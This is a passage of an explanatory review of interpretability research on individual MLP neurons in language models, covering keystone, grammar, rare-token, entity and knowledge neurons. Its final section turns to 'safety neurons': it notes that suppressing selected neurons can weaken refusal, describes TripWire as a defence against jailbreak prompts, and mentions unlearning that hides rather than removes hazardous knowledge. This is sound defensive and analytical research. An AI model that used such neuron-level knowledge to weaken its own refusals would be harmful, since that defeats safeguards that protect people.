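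Five separate sets of prompts picked out largely the same neurons, with an average overlap of 74–97% depending on the model. The effect on perplexity varied much more, as these results on C4, a collection of web text, show:

| Model | Unmodified | Keystone neurons zeroed | Equal number of random neurons zeroed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 11.8 | 522 | 11.8 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 12.4 | 18,824 | 13.8 |
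| Qwen2.5-7B | 11.7 | 115 | 12.8 |
| Qwen3-8B | 15.7 | 19.5 | 17.2 |

Without their keystone neurons, all four models scored zero on every benchmark, even though Qwen3-8B's perplexity rose by only 24%. Random guessing would score about 25% on one of the benchmarks, MMLU, because it is a multiple-choice test with four options. A score of zero therefore suggests that the models had stopped giving answers in a usable form, not just lost knowledge.

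Perplexity can miss such a failure because the model makes each prediction from genuine text. When it writes its own answer, it continues from its earlier mistakes, and these can accumulate. The generated text can therefore be very poor even if perplexity rises only modestly. But the benchmarks score only whether an answer is correct, so they can't show whether the text was ungrammatical, repetitive or fluent but wrong.

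Keystone neurons have high average activations that vary little relative to their size, but they seem to do more than add a constant. When the researchers replaced each neuron's activation in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with its average over a response, accuracy again fell to zero on all four benchmarks, which suggests that the small variations from token to token matter. In GPT-2 Small, by contrast, Balogh found that zeroing the Core neurons, which add more than half of their block's output on some tokens, raised perplexity by only 0.2%.

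Of the six studies, this one selects neurons by the measure closest to firing rate, but the two can still differ because the researchers recorded values before the nonlinearity. In a gated MLP block, a neuron can have a large value from the up matrix on every token and still contribute almost nothing if its gate is near zero. The researchers also zeroed attention channels and MLP neurons together, so the collapse may not come mainly from MLP neurons.

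A further experiment suggests that steadily active neurons can also support specific behaviours. Training only the weights of the keystone neurons in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to recognise unsafe content raised its accuracy from 71.5% to 82.8%, while training all the weights raised it to 75.7%. The result shows that these neurons can learn such a task, which doesn't fit a strict division in which the most active neurons handle only fluency, but it doesn't show what they did before the training.

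### Common neurons near the output

Chen and colleagues found general-purpose neurons in Llama-2-7B while looking for neurons tied to particular knowledge. They asked the model multiple-choice questions about school subjects and facts in several languages, and used gradients to estimate how much each neuron contributed to the correct answer. Some neurons were influential for many questions, and the researchers labelled a neuron "common" if it was in the influential group for more than 30% of questions.

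Most of the frequently firing neurons were in the last layer. To see which tokens they promote, the researchers multiplied the neurons' output vectors by the unembedding matrix and listed the highest-scoring tokens. One neuron promotes "in", "and" and "to", another promotes punctuation, and a third promotes the names of months.

Two other example neurons promote the letters B and C. The prompts told the model to answer with an option letter, so these neurons may be influential often in multiple-choice tests but rarely in other text, such as novels or news articles.

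Indirect evidence suggests that common neurons have broad effects. The researchers doubled the activations of the neurons selected for a question and compared the effect on that question with the effect on unrelated ones. Including common neurons made the intervention less specific. For the language questions, the average effect on the intended questions was 41.2 times as large as on unrelated ones when the researchers left out common neurons, but only 10.4 times as large when they included them.

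The experiment doesn't show that the common neurons keep text fluent, because it measured only the probability of the correct answer. The word lists are also limited evidence, since a neuron can slightly raise the score of "and" while acting mainly through the final normalisation. The researchers describe common neurons as active on a wide range of inputs but selected them by influence, so a neuron with a modest firing rate could qualify if it fired whenever the model was about to give an answer.

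### Negative inputs and grammar

The clearest evidence linking a small set of neurons to grammar comes from Kong and colleagues, who studied Llama 3.1 8B, Mistral 7B and Qwen3 8B. They selected neurons by the distribution of their gate inputs, the values that go into Swish. They rescaled each neuron's gate inputs to a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, then used Wasserstein distance to measure how far the distribution was from a bell curve. Wasserstein distance is the average distance that values would have to move to turn one distribution into the other.

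They took the 1% of neurons in each layer with the largest distances and set their negative gate inputs to zero. This made Swish behave like ReLU for negative inputs, while positive inputs still passed through Swish.

For comparison, they did the same to neurons whose distributions were closest to a bell curve, adding more neurons until perplexity rose by the same amount. This took 40% of neurons in Llama, 50% in Mistral and 20% in Qwen3.

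Both grammar tests present pairs of sentences that differ slightly, such as one with "the keys are" and one with "the keys is". A model passes if it gives the grammatical sentence a higher probability, so guessing would score 50%. BLiMP covers a broad range of grammar, while TSE concentrates on three kinds of rule, including agreement between subjects and verbs. The table gives accuracy in per cent:

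| Model and test | Unmodified | Unusual 1% of neurons changed | Perplexity-matched control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, BLiMP | 81.2 | 77.5 | 81.5 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, TSE | 84.4 | 55.2 | 85.9 |
| Mistral 7B, BLiMP | 83.3 | 77.9 | 82.8 |
| Mistral 7B, TSE | 84.6 | 54.6 | 87.2 |
| Qwen3 8B, BLiMP | 82.5 | 80.6 | 81.3 |
| Qwen3 8B, TSE | 84.8 | 78.6 | 82.4 |

Llama and Mistral fell almost to chance on TSE, while the control, with the same perplexity, scored slightly better than the unmodified model. Changes that produce the same perplexity can therefore affect grammar very differently. The losses on BLiMP, a broader test, were much smaller, so the models retained most of the grammar it covers.

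On eight tests of reasoning, knowledge and truthfulness, the pattern reversed in Llama. Changing the unusual neurons lowered accuracy by about 4 percentage points on average, while the control lowered it by about 11. In Qwen3, the average losses were close, at about 2.0 and 1.6 points, so the evidence that these neurons specialise in grammar is weaker there.

One neuron in Pythia 1.4B shows how a negative input can carry grammatical information. It gives similar input vectors very different values depending on whether the token is "for" or "the", but both values are often negative. GELU turns an input of −0.75 into about −0.17 and an input of −3 into about −0.004, so the two tokens still produce different outputs. In Llama, most of the increase in prediction error over the control was on determiners, auxiliaries, particles and punctuation, rather than on nouns or main verbs.

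How often these neurons fire depends on how firing is defined. If only positive gate values count as firing, these neurons would be inactive on exactly the tokens where the intervention changed their output. Many of those tokens could count as firings under a cutoff on absolute activation.

Determiners and punctuation are very common, so neurons that distinguish them could well fire often. If they do, the results would support the claim that frequently firing neurons carry fluency. The results would still count against the idea that all frequently firing neurons contribute in the same general way, because changing a much larger group in the control left grammar almost intact.

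### Neurons behind grammatical categories

Saki Norouzi and colleagues looked for neurons in Llama-3-8B that influence whether the next word is a noun, verb, adjective or adverb. They used unfinished sentences from the British National Corpus. To avoid ambiguous cases, they kept only those for which the original next word and ten completions by GPT-4o-mini all had the same grammatical category.

They used gradients to estimate each neuron's influence on the predicted word and kept the 5% most influential neurons in each layer for each sentence. From these, they took the 100 neurons per layer that appeared most often for each grammatical category. A chi-squared test then removed neurons that appeared about as often as expected across all categories. That step favours neurons with selective effects and would exclude many general-purpose neurons, however often they fire.

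The remaining 5,228 neurons made up 1.1% of the model's MLP neurons. Disabling them changed the grammatical category of the predicted word in 41.2% of cases on average, compared with 3.6% for the same number of randomly chosen neurons. The rate ranged from 22.3% when the original prediction was a noun to 59.2% when it was an adjective.

A word from a different category isn't necessarily ungrammatical. For example, "The children were" can continue with the adjective "happy" or the verb "playing". Choosing sentences with consistent completions makes such cases less likely, but the experiment did not directly test whether the new sentences were grammatical.

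The comparison with random neurons is also an easier test than a comparison with neurons that affect perplexity equally. Disabling any set of highly influential neurons would probably change more words than disabling random ones, and some of the new words would belong to other categories. The result shows that a small set of neurons strongly affects word choice, but it shows less clearly that these neurons specialise in grammar.

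The researchers also trained classifiers to identify the next word's category based on which of the selected neurons were among the most influential. The classifiers averaged 84% accuracy, compared with about 42% for always guessing "noun". But the influence scores depend on the probability of the predicted word, so they already contain information about the answer. The high accuracy therefore doesn't show that the category can be identified from the neurons' activations alone.

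### Groups of neurons for phrases and individual words

Shilov and colleagues searched Llama-3.1-8B for groups of neurons that work together, without deciding in advance what the groups should do. For each of 10 million prompts, they found the five neurons in each layer that most influenced the predicted token. They measured a neuron's influence by multiplying its activation by the gradient of the prediction, which shows how sensitive the prediction is to that activation.

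Next, they linked neurons that appeared together more often than expected by chance and used a clustering algorithm to divide them into "communities" of at most 128 neurons. They counted a community as explaining a prompt if the prediction changed substantially when they removed the community, but not when they kept it and zeroed most other MLP neurons in the same layers.

A language model then sorted 5,281 of the communities by function. The researchers warn that its labels may be inaccurate or too broad.

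| Function | Share of communities | Share of the prompts they explain |
|---|---|---|
| Common phrases | 42.3% | 31.3% |
| Suppressing or adjusting particular tokens | 19.5% | 19.6% |
| Formatting | 9.3% | 19.4% |
| Topic vocabulary | 9.0% | 3.0% |
| Completing words from fragments | 8.0% | 6.0% |
| Retrieval and computation | 3.7% | 2.9% |
| Grammar | 2.9% | 15.3% |
| Other | 5.3% | 2.5% |

Communities for common phrases are the largest class, and many have narrow roles. One promotes "each" only when the next words should be "each other". Grammar communities are fewer, but each accounts for about seven times as many prompts on average. One group of nine neurons determines whether "is" or "are" follows "there".

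Some communities of neurons calibrate the probabilities of individual words. After "we could conceivably give", the model gives "fractions" a probability of 0.21. Without two neurons in layer 29, this rises to 0.74. These selective neurons mainly prevent the model from overpredicting one word, whereas an entropy neuron changes confidence across the whole vocabulary.

Even the most widely useful communities explain few prompts. In one version of the search, the top ten together covered about 1.5% of all prompts, an average of 0.15% each. These figures count only the prompts where a community passes the causal tests. Its neurons could also fire on many other tokens, either without being decisive there or while contributing to a different community.

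Together, the communities explained at least one layer's contribution on 10.3% of new prompts, compared with about 3% for communities with shuffled members. The remaining predictions may depend on larger groups, neurons that the search missed, or attention. Frequently firing neurons could still be important for many of those predictions.

The "always on" neurons could be important for the predictions that the communities explain. The researchers removed 17 of these neurons from the communities, but left those in the tested layers active when checking whether a community was sufficient. A community that passed may therefore have depended on them. The researchers also never ablated the always-on neurons alone, which would have tested more directly whether fluent text depends on them.

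In a smaller experiment with 1 million prompts, selecting neurons by activation size alone produced communities that explained 2.7% of prompts, about the same as shuffled communities. Communities based on both activation and gradient explained 9.9%. A neuron's activation size on a prompt was therefore a poor predictor of whether it belonged to a group that determined the next word. Firing rates could give a different result, because they measure how often a neuron is active across a corpus rather than how strongly it responds to one prompt.

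## Neurons for rare words and for facts about named entities

The two-group hypothesis assigns both rare words and obscure names to rarely firing neurons, but rare tokens and rare entities are different things. Thailand's King Vajiralongkorn is well known, yet a model has to build his name from several rare tokens. An obscure novelist called Mary Hill would have a name made of two very common words. A neuron that helps a model predict rare tokens may therefore not help it recall facts about obscure people.

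### Measuring influence on rare tokens

Three 2025 papers led by Jing Liu study the neurons that most affect a model's predictions of rare tokens. The first, *Emergent Specialization* (Liu, Wang and Li, 2025), identified such neurons in the last MLP layer of GPT-2 and Pythia models. In the second, Liu asked whether these neurons form clusters. The third, *Distributed Specialization*, repeated much of the analysis with a stricter definition of a rare token.

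All three rely on mean ablation. If neuron $i$ has activation $h_i$ and average activation $\bar h_i$, ablating it changes the final residual stream from $r$ to

$$\tilde r^{(i)} = r + (\bar h_i - h_i)\,w_i.$$

Only the final normalisation and the unembedding matrix come after this layer, so no later neuron can compensate for the change. The researchers then compare the loss before and after on each of $N$ rare tokens:

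$$\Delta_i = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{t=1}^{N}\big|L_t - \tilde L_t^{(i)}\big|.$$

Because influence uses the absolute change in loss, a neuron can have high influence without improving predictions on average. If ablating it raised the loss by 0.1 on half of the rare tokens and lowered it by 0.1 on the other half, its influence would be 0.1 but its average effect would be zero. Liu and colleagues do distinguish "boosting" neurons, which make rare tokens more likely, from "suppressing" neurons, which make them less likely.

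Each paper uses a sample of 25,088 tokens from C4, but they define rare tokens differently:

| Paper | Rare tokens | Most influential group |
|---|---|---|
| Liu and colleagues | Correctly spelled English words from the less frequent half of tokens | 1.7% of neurons in Pythia-410M |
| Liu | The less frequent half of tokens | 15–20 neurons |
| *Distributed Specialization* | The least frequent 15%, after removing the very rarest | About 1% of neurons |

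An appendix to the second paper gives another cutoff, fewer than 100 appearances in a large corpus of web text. The third paper excludes the rarest tokens because they behaved inconsistently, though these would be the most relevant to a claim about neurons that handle unusual inputs.

### Three regimes of influence

The researchers rank the neurons from most to least influential and plot influence against rank, with both axes logarithmic. Part of the curve is close to a straight line, which means that influence follows a power law:

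$$\log \Delta \approx \beta - \kappa \log(\text{rank}).$$

In Pythia-410M, about 11% of the layer's neurons follow this line. The 87.4% ranked below them have less influence than the line predicts, and the top 1.7%, or about 70 neurons, have more. The researchers call this top group the plateau, although influence within it still falls with rank at about the same slope as on the line.

For common tokens, Liu found that a neuron's influence falls with its rank as a power law with exponent $\kappa = 1.84$ and no plateau, so doubling the rank divides the influence by about 3.6. For rare tokens, the 15–20 most influential neurons were more than 0.5 above the power law's prediction on the log scale. If these are natural logarithms, each had at least 65% more influence than predicted.

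The plateau appears in GPT-2 and Pythia models of several sizes. In Pythia, the top-ranked neurons lie close to the line early in training and gradually rise above it. Liu and colleagues found that the eigenvalues of the influential neurons' weight correlation matrices, which describe how variation is divided among independent directions, had a heavier tail than those of random neurons, another sign that training shapes the influential neurons differently. The tail exponent, which is lower for heavier tails, was between 1.6 and 4.3 for the influential groups and between 6.4 and 9.3 for random ones. Only three of the ten influential groups had an exponent below 2, the level that the theory behind this measure usually treats as a sign of specialisation.

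None of this establishes two separate groups of neurons. The influence curve bends but has no gap between the plateau and the rest. In the first paper, the distance from the line also grows with a neuron's rank within the plateau, so the boundary depends on where the researchers place the cutoff.

Part of the contrast with common tokens may come from the loss. If the correct token has probability $p$, raising its logit by a small $\varepsilon$ lowers the loss by about $(1-p)\varepsilon$. That is $0.1\varepsilon$ for a token with a probability of 0.9 and $0.99\varepsilon$ for one with a probability of 0.01. The same change to the logits can therefore seem ten times as influential when the correct token is unlikely, as rare tokens often are. But this would raise the whole curve for rare tokens, not only its top end.

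Token-frequency neurons, which Stolfo and colleagues found in the last layer of the same model, are better candidates. Ablating one would change the loss on nearly every rare token, so it could easily belong to the plateau without responding to any particular rare word.

### Whether the neurons work as a group

Liu and colleagues wanted to know whether the plateau neurons work together. One of their measures is effective dimension, the number of independent patterns needed to describe a group's activity. To calculate it, they record the activations of $N$ neurons on many tokens and find the eigenvalues $\lambda_j$ of the covariance matrix, from largest to smallest. The effective dimension is the smallest $d$ for which

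$$\frac{\sum_{j=1}^{d}\lambda_j}{\sum_{j=1}^{N}\lambda_j} \ge 0.95.$$

Fifty independent neurons with equal variance would have an effective dimension of 48, since 47 patterns would explain only 94% of the variance. If all fifty rose and fell together, the effective dimension would be 1. In *Distributed Specialization*, the effective dimension of plateau neurons was 72–81% of their number, compared with 82–90% for random neurons.

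This is weak evidence of coordination, because the effective dimension also falls when some neurons vary more than others. If the fifty neurons were independent but ten of them had ten times the variance of the rest, the effective dimension would be 43, or 86% of the number of neurons. Mean ablation has the largest effect on neurons whose activations are often far from their average, so the plateau may well contain more high-variance neurons than a random group does.

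Two other measures give conflicting results. Liu and colleagues report an average cosine similarity of 0.41 between the activations of plateau neurons, compared with 0.03 for random ones. But the correlations in their appendix are only 0.004 to 0.052, and in GPT-2 Large they are no higher than for random neurons. Cosine similarity, unlike correlation, doesn't subtract each neuron's average activation first, so two neurons that are both moderately active most of the time can have a high cosine similarity even if their fluctuations are unrelated.

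Liu also tested whether the plateau neurons form clusters, meaning groups with correlated activity. These clusters would not be spatial, although the paper describes the neurons as "spatially distributed". Neurons in an MLP layer have no positions, and reordering them along with their weights would not change the model.

The test links any two neurons whose activations have a correlation above 0.1 in absolute value, then uses an algorithm to divide the network into communities. Modularity measures how much stronger the links within communities are than one would expect from each neuron's total links:

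$$Q = \sum_{c}\left[\frac{W_c}{m} - \left(\frac{K_c}{2m}\right)^2\right].$$

Here $m$ is the total strength of all links in the network, $W_c$ is the strength of the links inside community $c$, and $K_c$ is the sum of the total link strengths of the neurons in that community. The first term is the share of link strength inside the community, and the second is the share expected by chance. Liu used a version that treats positive and negative correlations separately. Plateau neurons scored between 0.03 and 0.11, random neurons scored between 0.04 and 0.09, and none of the differences was statistically significant.

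*Distributed Specialization* reaches the same conclusion with less convincing numbers. It bases its links on mutual information, which also captures relationships that correlation misses. The plateau neurons scored 0.27–0.39 and the random neurons 0.15–0.19. The difference was significant in only one of five models, which the researchers take as evidence against clusters. But in all five, the plateau neurons scored 1.5 to 2.5 times as high as the random ones, so whether they form clusters seems to be an open question.

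Another possibility is that particular attention heads direct rare tokens to these neurons. Liu disabled heads in Pythia-410M and GPT-2 XL and measured how the plateau neurons' activation changed. Activation fell by about 8% when the most influential head was disabled, about 7% when a random head was disabled, and 42–45% when every head in a layer was disabled. These figures measure the neurons' activity, not the model's accuracy. They make a single dedicated head unlikely, but if several heads direct rare tokens to the neurons, the others could still do so when one is disabled.

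### Whether neurons for rare tokens fire rarely

None of the three papers reports how often the plateau neurons fire. Liu describes them as largely inactive on common tokens, but the evidence is only about their influence. A neuron can be highly active before a common token and still have little influence, for instance because the model already assigns a high probability to its prediction.

A model predicts each token from the activations at the position before it. To affect the prediction of "ocelot" in "the ocelot", a neuron in the last layer has to be active on "the". So a neuron that helped predict rare nouns might fire on a large share of all articles and adjectives.

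The measure of influence tends to give low scores to neurons that rarely fire, because it averages over all rare tokens. A neuron that changes the loss by 2 for one rare word in a thousand and has no effect on the others has an influence of 0.002. A neuron that changes the loss by 0.01 on every rare token has an influence of 0.01, five times as high. The second neuron is therefore more likely to be in the plateau, even though the first is much closer to a specialist.

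The difference between cosine similarity and correlation gives a rough estimate of how often the neurons fire. If two neurons fire independently, each with a fixed activation on a share $f$ of tokens and zero otherwise, their correlation is zero but their cosine similarity is $f$. Under this simple model, plateau neurons, with a similarity of 0.41 and almost no correlation, would fire on about 40% of tokens, and random neurons, with a similarity of 0.03, would fire on about 3%.

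These percentages are unreliable estimates, because real activations are not simply on or off and the two measures may not come from exactly the same data. Still, they suggest that the neurons with the most influence on rare tokens fire more often than others in the layer, the opposite of what the hypothesis predicts.

### Entity cells

Research on named entities provides the closest match to the hypothesis's specialists. In *Friends and Grandmothers in Silico*, Yona, Barzilay and colleagues (2026) looked for single neurons that let a model retrieve facts about a particular person, place or work. They call these neurons entity cells, after the "grandmother cell" of neuroscience, a hypothetical brain cell that responds to one particular person.

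Their main experiments use Qwen2.5-7B, a model with 28 layers. To find the cell for an entity such as Donald Trump, they:

1. Give the model prompts such as "The origin of Donald Trump" and "The role of Donald Trump".
2. Record every MLP neuron's activation at the last token of the name.
3. Standardise each activation by subtracting the neuron's average on 399 generic prompts and dividing by its standard deviation on them, which gives $z$.
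4. Score each neuron by the square of its average $z$ divided by the standard deviation of $z$ across the prompts about the entity, and select the neuron with the highest score.

Neurons score higher when they respond strongly and consistently to the name. In 99% of cases, the selected neuron was in one of the first six layers.

The researchers report using only two prompts per entity, which makes the score sensitive to chance. A neuron with $z$ values of 3.00 and 3.01 would score more than four times as high as one with values of 10 and 10.5, even though the second neuron responds far more strongly. They therefore tested whether each selected neuron affected the model's answers.

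In the first test, they multiplied the neuron's activation by a factor that they lowered in steps from 1 to −3. They scaled recall so that 1 is the model's normal performance and 0 is roughly its performance when the question contains an unfamiliar name. For the Obama cell, recall of facts about Obama fell to 0.123, while recall of facts about Trump stayed at 0.996. The model could still continue the prompt fluently.

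Of the 200 cells, 131 passed this test, meaning that the change damaged recall of their own entity without destabilising the model. The researchers call these cells trustworthy. Cells for people passed less often (26 of 48) than cells for places (56 of 82). Some cells for famous entities failed, including those for China, Italy and Muhammad Ali.

This is the clearest evidence so far for the third part of the two-group claim, because changing one neuron disabled a narrow ability and left others nearly intact. But the intervention does more than remove the neuron. At a factor of −3, the neuron subtracts three times the vector it would normally add, which could interfere with recall even if the model could do without the neuron's normal contribution.

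The second test worked in the other direction, with the researchers replacing the name in a question with "X", as in "Who is the spouse of X?". They set the model's internal state at that position to an average over many entities and then activated the cell for the missing entity. They used the 109 questions the model could answer when the name was included, counting an answer as correct if its first token was among the model's five most likely predictions.

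The model answered 63.3% of these questions with the correct entity's neuron active, compared with 1.8% with another entity's neuron and 1.8% with the average state alone. Activating five neurons instead of one worked for only one more entity, so a single neuron was usually enough in this setting.

The 63.3% probably overestimates what a cell does in normal use. For each entity, the researchers tried nine strengths of activation, up to 200 times the normal difference from the average state, and reported the best result. They acknowledge that this makes the figure optimistic. The average state also encodes that "X" is some kind of entity, so the cell only has to specify which one.

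### What makes an entity cell fire

The search often selected the same neuron for different forms of a name. It selected one neuron for both "FBI" and the agency's full name, and another for "Paris" in several scripts. The Obama neuron remained the top choice for most misspellings and variants of his name. These neurons therefore seem to respond to more than a particular string of letters, unlike the token-detecting neurons in the early layers of OPT.

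Other cases are less clear. In the list of 200 cells, Japan shares its cell with the Empire of Japan, Madrid with the football club Atlético de Madrid, and Troy with Helen of Troy. Both names in each pair end in the same word, and the researchers recorded the activations at that word. These cells may respond mainly to the word, or they may represent a place associated with both entities.

The study doesn't measure how often the cells fire on ordinary text. A cell that responded only to Obama would fire very rarely on most corpora. The list also includes trustworthy cells for the films *Up* and *Seven* and the television series *Friends*, whose titles are everyday words. If the *Up* cell also fires on the ordinary word, it could fire much more often than the Obama cell.

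The search is biased towards neurons that are usually quiet. Suppose two neurons respond identically to a name and have an average activation of zero on generic prompts. If their standard deviations on those prompts are 0.1 and 1, the first neuron scores ten times as high as the second. So if entity cells turned out to fire rarely, that would be partly because of how the researchers chose them.

### Weaker results in six other models

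Yona and colleagues repeated the procedure in six more models. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, which is the original model further trained to follow instructions, had the same top cell for 190 of the 200 entities, and 123 cells passed the suppression test. This result shows that entity cells can survive further training, but not that they develop in independently trained models.

In Qwen3-8B, a newer model from the same family, the top cells were again mostly in early layers, but their effects were weaker. Only 42 entities remained after the researchers required both a trustworthy cell and a correct answer when the model saw the name. In the four models from other families, few cells passed the suppression test:

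| Model | Trustworthy cells, out of 200 | Of these, cells that passed the activation test |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 131 | 75 |
| OLMo-7B | 37 | 23 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 40 | 5 |
| Mistral-7B | 40 | 5 |
| OpenLLaMA-7B | 33 | 12 |

Passing the activation test here required restoring at least 30% of the answer's normal probability and clearly beating both controls. OLMo-7B did best outside the Qwen family, but suppressing one of its neurons also damaged recall of the control entity. In these four models, alternative forms of a name led to exactly the same neuron in only 30–50% of attempts, and the selected neurons were spread over more layers.

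One explanation is that other models represent an entity with several neurons. A search that selects one neuron at a time could miss such a group or find a member that has little effect alone. The researchers also suggest that differences in training data could make the cells easier to find in Qwen2.5.

### Popular names and obscure ones

The study does not test recall of obscure names, which is what the two-group hypothesis is about. The researchers built their list of 200 entities from countries, cities and widely known people, then filled it with the most popular remaining entities in PopQA, a set of questions based on Wikidata. They write that coverage is higher for popular entities, but the list contains only popular ones.

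The number of neurons also limits how many entities could have their own. The first six layers of Qwen2.5-7B have about 114,000 neurons, and English Wikipedia has about 7 million articles. If a model stored facts about even a tenth of their subjects, it would have about six entities for every neuron in those layers. Most obscure entities would have to share neurons, perhaps with each entity using a unique combination.

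Sharing neurons between entities would weaken the link between rare names and rare firing. Suppose a model identified an obscure Norwegian composer through one neuron for Norwegian names, another for composers and a third for the nineteenth century. The three would rarely fire together, but each would also fire for many other people. Suppressing any one of them would therefore affect the model's predictions about those people too.

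A direct test would apply the same procedure to entities with a wide range of popularity and measure each cell's firing rate on a large corpus. It would have to use facts that the model can normally recall, since suppressing a neuron can't disrupt recall that already fails. That would leave fewer usable questions about obscure entities. Even for popular entities with a trustworthy cell, Qwen2.5-7B had the correct answer among its top five predictions for only 41.6% of questions.

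### The dispute over knowledge neurons

An entity cell gives access to many facts about one entity. The older idea of a "knowledge neuron" is narrower because it links neurons to a single fact. Dai and colleagues introduced the idea in 2022 in a study of BERT, an early transformer that fills in missing words. They searched for neurons that mattered across different phrasings of the same fact.

Their method, integrated gradients, estimates how much each neuron contributes to the probability of the correct answer. It raises the activations from zero to their actual values in small steps and adds up how strongly the probability responds to each neuron along the way. If $P$ is the probability of the answer as a function of the activations $h$, neuron $i$'s contribution is

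$$h_i\int_0^1 \frac{\partial P(\alpha h)}{\partial h_i}\,d\alpha.$$

The neurons' contributions add up to the answer's probability with the neurons at their actual values minus its probability with all of them set to zero.

Balogh applied this method to the last layer of GPT-2 Small, using 20 factual prompts and selecting the 20 most influential neurons for each. Eight neurons each appeared for 16 to 19 of the prompts, whereas if the neurons stored individual facts, a prompt about Paris should select different ones from a prompt about Jupiter. On average, 7.3 of the 20 neurons were among the 27 that Balogh had already named in that layer, compared with about 0.18 expected by chance.

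As Balogh acknowledges, the comparison with chance somewhat exaggerates the overlap because both groups consist of influential neurons. The repetition across unrelated facts is harder to explain if each neuron stores a particular fact.

Three of these eight neurons (N2, N2460 and N2600) belong to the default-on group and fire on 79–88% of Wikipedia tokens. A neuron can therefore be among the most influential for a specific fact and still be active on most text.

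Balogh then zeroed the 20 selected neurons for each prompt. The probability of the correct answer rose by 8.0 percentage points on average, though it should have fallen if the neurons stored the fact. It rose for 17 of the 20 prompts, by as much as 24.3 points, hardly changed for two, and fell by 2.1 points for one. Ablating attention heads lowered the probability by 1.4 points.

Balogh concludes that factual information reaches the last layer through attention, while the selected neurons push the prediction towards common function words. Removing these neurons lets the model produce the factual answer. On this account, the frequently firing neurons support ordinary text, as the two-group hypothesis predicts, but somewhat impair factual recall.

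There is another possible explanation. One of the eight neurons, N2910, is among the entropy neurons that Stolfo and colleagues found, which lower the model's confidence without changing its ranking of tokens. Removing such a neuron would raise the probability of a correct answer that already ranks first, even if the neuron had nothing to do with function words.

How Balogh ranked the neurons could also matter. Integrated gradients gives a negative value to a neuron that makes the answer less likely. If he selected neurons by the size of their contribution, whatever its sign, his list would include some of these, and zeroing them would make the answer more likely. Zeroing only neurons with large positive contributions would be a fairer test of whether the layer stores facts.

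A separate experiment supports the view that this layer retrieves few facts. For 160 factual prompts, Balogh added up the contributions of the roughly 3,000 neurons he had not named, starting with the largest. The correct answer reached the top ten for only 18 prompts. It came first when the context nearly determined it, as with "second" after "300,000 km per". For a prompt ending in "France is", "Paris" ranked 6,092nd using these neurons alone and fifth in the full model.

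In a smaller test with five pairs of countries, copying the selected neurons' activations from one prompt to another never transferred the capital city.

These results apply only to the last layer of one small model. Balogh accepts earlier evidence that MLP blocks in the middle layers promote correct answers, and he leaves open whether Dai and colleagues were right about BERT. His findings are also compatible with the existence of entity cells, since those are mostly in the first six of 28 layers. A model could identify an entity in its early layers, retrieve facts about it in the middle layers and use the last layer mainly to adjust the prediction.

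### Facts spread over many neurons

If several groups of neurons can retrieve the same fact, a search for a single knowledge neuron may find only part of the mechanism. Nanda, Rajamanoharan and colleagues (2023) had already tried to reverse-engineer factual recall at the level of neurons in *Fact Finding*. Their work helped lead many researchers to think recall is spread across many neurons and to doubt that studying them one at a time could explain it.

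In November 2026, Shone and Dunlap, working in Anthropic's Fellows Program, re-examined that doubt. They looked at both what makes each neuron fire and what it adds to the output, and tested their interpretations by switching neurons off. They confirmed that making a model get a fact wrong usually requires changing many neurons. But the model recalled facts through several interpretable paths, and the neurons involved generally represented concepts related to the fact, so a fact can be spread across many neurons and still be readable from individual ones.

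This seems to conflict with the entity cells, where changing one neuron was often enough. But the interventions differ, and multiplying an activation by −3 is more disruptive than switching the neuron off. The model may matter too. Shone and Dunlap's example of a neuron involved in two unrelated facts comes from Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. Yona and colleagues also tested that model, and only five of its 200 entity cells passed both of their tests, as one would expect if recall in that model usually depends on several neurons.

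Distributed recall also makes it harder to delete knowledge. In the companion piece, *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) examined models that other researchers had trained to forget hazardous cybersecurity information. Most of the methods they tested appeared to hide the knowledge rather than remove it. A model that can no longer answer a question may still contain the fact, so a failure to recall it after an intervention doesn't prove that the affected neurons stored it.

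The main difficulty for the two-group hypothesis is that a neuron used for an obscure fact may also have much more common uses. For example, an automated description of the texts that activate the neuron that adds "John" for both the password-cracking tool and the Gospel author doesn't mention the name. The neuron's firing rate would depend on how often all of those texts occur, so it would be a poor measure of how obscure any one fact is.

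## Neurons involved in refusing harmful requests

Refusal should be a good test of the two-group hypothesis, because developers deliberately train models to do it and ordinary text rarely calls for it. Several papers from 2026 describe "safety neurons" that help a model refuse harmful requests, often with the aim of making refusal more robust. Suppressing small, selected sets of neurons can weaken refusal. These studies identify neurons by contrastive selection rather than firing rate, so a safety neuron could fire rarely or on almost every token.

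### Choosing neurons by contrast

Contrastive selection has four steps:

1. Collect a set of harmful prompts and a set of harmless ones.
2. Run the model on every prompt and record each neuron's activation, often at the last token, where attention can draw on the whole prompt.
3. Calculate an effect size for each neuron, which measures how differently it responds to the two sets.
4. Keep the neurons whose effect size passes a cutoff.

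One common effect size is Cohen's $d$, the difference between the two average activations divided by their typical spread:

$$d = \frac{\bar a_{\text{harmful}} - \bar a_{\text{harmless}}}{\sqrt{\tfrac12\big(s_{\text{harmful}}^2 + s_{\text{harmless}}^2\big)}}.$$

If a neuron averages 1.5 on harmful prompts and 0.5 on harmless ones, with a standard deviation of 0.5 on both, $d$ is 2. If the activations also follow bell curves, a random harmful prompt activates the neuron more strongly than a random harmless one about 92% of the time. This percentage, known as the AUROC, is another common effect size.

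The cutoff largely determines how many neurons a study finds. In *Do VLMs Share Safety Neurons Across Modalities?*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026) looked for safety neurons in ten models that accept both text and images. They kept neurons whose scores were more than three standard deviations from their layer's average, which left 1,800 to 2,300 per model out of roughly a million. But if the scores followed a bell curve, about 2,700 would pass that cutoff regardless of what the neurons did, so they treated these neurons only as candidates for further tests.

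Zhao, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Tripwire*, instead fixed the number in advance, usually at 1,000 or 2,500. Their method, TripWire, defends against prompts designed to get around a model's refusals.

Both studies count the gate and up values of a gated neuron separately, so one neuron can appear twice.

### Chance finds and general-purpose neurons

TripWire screens 1,060,864 gate and up values in Qwen2.5-7B. Even if none of them responded to harmfulness, about 53,000 would pass a test at the 5% level by chance.

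To limit such false finds, Zhao and colleagues use the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure. They test whether each neuron's average differs between the two prompt sets and sort the resulting $p$-values from smallest to largest. They then find the largest $k$ for which

$$p_{(k)} \le \frac{k}{m}\,\alpha,$$

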